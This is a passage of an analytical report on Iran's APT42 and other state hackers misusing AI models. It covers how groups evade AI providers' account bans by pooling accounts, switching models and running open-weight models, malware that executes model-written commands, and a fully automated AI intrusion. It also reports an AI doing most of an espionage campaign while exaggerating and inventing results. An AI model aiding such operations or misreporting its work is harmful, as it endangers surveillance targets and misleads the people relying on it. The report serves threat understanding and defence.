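New accounts are not hard to get. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described hackers who used automated tools to register accounts and pooled accounts with several AI companies, which makes losing any one account matter less. The groups it named as examples were linked to China, and it did not say that APT42 used these methods.

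A group can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of malicious users who appeared to rely on more than one model. The next report under that title, from February 2026, adds that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. APT42 seems to fit this pattern, since Google wrote in February that the group used "generative AI models, including Gemini".

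Open-weight models can run on a group's own computers without an account. They are good enough for simple database work, as the Chicago crime-records system showed. An intelligence unit would have another reason to prefer one, because its schemas and questions would never reach an American company.

Other state hackers have already turned to open models. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* reports that Google found a Chinese-linked group running one inside its victims' cloud systems. The group used the victims' computing power and left less of a trail than it would have with a commercial service. Joyce, discussing the criminal market for AI tools, conceded that "there are no direct mitigations" to stop hackers from developing their own.

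Closing accounts still hinders the people who lose them. Google's February investigation found that hackers struggle to develop custom models and rely on mature commercial ones. Xanthorox, a criminal service that advertised its own private AI, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Sanctions add to the difficulty for Iran, whose AI ambitions face severe economic and technical limits, according to *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), an assessment by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future. But translating questions into SQL takes a much less capable model than finding new software flaws does, so losing Gemini would probably hurt this project less than it would hurt more ambitious ones.

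### APT42's use of Gemini in 2026

In its February 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described APT42 using Gemini to find official email addresses and research potential business partners to come up with a believable reason for contact. APT42 also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. APT42's long deceptions need this kind of preparation, which once took an operator hours of reading.

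The same report describes a lot more programming than Google found in its January 2025 study. APT42 was using Gemini as an "engineering platform" to debug, write code and research ways to exploit software flaws. Google again disabled the assets involved.

Morris names two of the tools, a program that collects information from Google Maps and a system for managing SIM cards. Neither appears in the text of Google's report, but the report's diagram of APT42's activity may be the source. The SIM card system could help operators run many phone numbers at once, which would suit a group that approaches its targets on WhatsApp. Both the tools and the Data Processing Agent deal with places and phone numbers, but this is too general to show a connection.

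The February findings don't show whether APT42 came straight back after Google closed the group's accounts. They cover the last quarter of 2025, which began five weeks before Google announced the closures on 5 November, and Google did not say when in that quarter APT42 was active.

Google's May 2026 report names neither APT42 nor the data tool. This omission is weak evidence that the group had stopped, because Iranian hackers were having trouble getting online. The security firm ESET (2026) found that Iran-aligned groups had been less active in the months before April, most likely because the Iranian government's internet restrictions hindered them. According to Recorded Future, the blackout began on 8 January and lasted 88 days.

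The clearest evidence that APT42 still had access comes from findings that Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 8 September 2026, covering the months since May. Ynetnews' *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations* describes APT42 using language models to help develop infrastructure for attacks. APT42 was also experimenting with taking apart software licensing systems to try to get around corporate defences. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) lists more familiar uses, such as finding targets' email addresses and translating messages. Google said it had blocked the accounts and projects it identified.

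The closures may have slowed APT42 down, but it was still able to use Gemini months after the first ones, for work at least as technical as before. Neither news article mentions a tool for searching personal data. APT42 could have abandoned the project, finished it or moved it to a model that Google can't see, and Google's later findings would look the same in each case.

Google Threat Intelligence Group issued another report on 16 November 2026. Otto's (2026) short news article about it, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, does not mention APT42 or Iran, but it could easily have left out a minor finding about either.

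### Productivity or a new phase?

In the summary of its November 2025 report, Google announces a "new operational phase of AI abuse" in which hackers no longer use AI only for productivity. But it compared APT42's activity, including the data tool, with its earlier findings about hackers using AI for productivity rather than for novel capabilities.

The two statements are about different things. Google based its claim of a new phase on malware that consults a language model while it runs. It listed five malicious programs with AI features, three seen in real operations and two experimental. The Data Processing Agent was not on the list but appeared in a later part of the report, on state hackers who use AI to support work they already do. Someone who read only the summary could easily mistake APT42's tool for an example of the new phase.

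But Google did not apply these labels very carefully. The same part of the report has a section called "Attempting to Develop Novel Capabilities with AI", about a North Korean group that used Gemini to write code, research software flaws and improve its tools. Google's description does not make that work sound more novel than APT42's.

"Productivity" fairly describes the technology, since text-to-SQL is an ordinary office tool and Iran's Kashef database was already linking people's records without it. But the word reflects how new a method is, not how much harm it can do. Making an old kind of search quick and easy could endanger more people than inventive malware that copies files from a few computers.

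### How the case compares with others

Google's best evidence for a new phase was PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. Google identified it in June 2025, and Ukraine's government computer emergency team also reported it as LAMEHUG. The malware was disguised as an image generator. It prompted an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, for commands to collect documents and details of the victim's computer, ran the commands without checking them, and sent the results to the hackers.

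APT28's PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query a language model in a live operation, so it is stronger evidence of real use than APT42's tool. But the model only supplied the commands. APT28 had already decided what to steal and had written the requests into the program.

A case that OpenAI reported in October 2025 is much closer in purpose. OpenAI banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. The Washington Times (2025) notes that the user did not ask ChatGPT to build the system.

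APT42 went further because it was developing and testing software, but the Chinese request was more openly about surveillance because it named both the ethnic group and the purpose. A filter that checks only the text has a good chance of catching such a request, but much less chance of catching a developer who pastes in a schema and asks for a query.

OpenAI also banned a user who asked for help with a social media "probe", described as a tool to scan sites such as Facebook and Reddit for political, ethnic and religious content. The user did not use OpenAI's model for the monitoring itself, and the company could not verify whether any Chinese government body had used the tool.

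Anthropic had a much fuller view of the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. It reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. By its estimate, the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions. Claude also exaggerated some of its results and invented others, so the operators still had to check them.

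| Case | Purpose | What the AI did | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT42's data tool | Search personal records | Turned questions into queries | Development and testing only |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Steal documents in Ukraine | Wrote commands that ran without a check | Live operations |
| Uyghur travel warnings | Flag travel by an ethnic minority | Helped with a proposal | None reported |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Break into about 30 organisations | Did most of the work under human direction | A few successful break-ins |

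APT42's tool was much less autonomous than the Claude campaign, and there is much less proof that it was used. The evidence for it is also weaker than for the Iranian surveillance work that Anthropic described in 2026, in which one unit claimed to have profiled thousands of people. The two hacking cases, PROMPTSTEAL and the Claude campaign, were ways of getting information, while APT42 wanted help using information about people once someone had it.

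### Faster methods or new ones?

Recorded Future concluded in July 2026 that AI had "very likely accelerated existing Iranian capabilities" in hacking, propaganda, warfare and domestic repression, without creating new ones. Iran's hackers still relied on methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and destructive malware. One campaign against Iranian activists in January 2026 showed signs of AI-written code, but the security firm HarfangLab found that AI had not made up for the attackers' hasty work and lack of technical understanding.

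The data tool fits this assessment well. Recorded Future also describes another example of the same kind of surveillance, a Russian facial recognition system called FindFace. Citing an investigation by the journalism group Forbidden Stories, it reports that Iranian security bodies have had access to FindFace since 2019, years before APT42 opened a Gemini account, and that the system can draw a "social map" of a person's relationships.

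Recorded Future's assessment relied on Google's February report for much of what it said about APT42, so the two companies' agreement about the group is partly based on the same evidence. Recorded Future also acknowledged that Iran's internet blackouts had left large gaps in what outsiders could observe.

Four months later, Google reported an attack that does look new. According to Otto, Google's analysts believe that Russian-speaking hackers carried out the first cyberattack in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. The system watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaws they fixed, and attacked computers that might still have those flaws. Data on the hackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not attribute the attack to a named group or a state. It also found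 that such tools leave conspicuous traces that defenders can look for.

This finding doesn't contradict Recorded Future, which was judging Iran's record in the first half of 2026. The two countries' hackers may be at different stages. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, drew a similar contrast in The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*. He said Iran and North Korea had been early to use AI to deceive people, while Chinese hackers were developing various uses for agents.

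APT42 may not have to invent such agents to benefit from them. Google saw hackers using freely available attack frameworks against a US aerospace organisation and targets across Asia, and it expects the use of these frameworks to spread. If automated break-ins become easy, intelligence services could have more stolen databases than their analysts can search by hand. A tool that answers questions about those databases in plain language would then become more useful.
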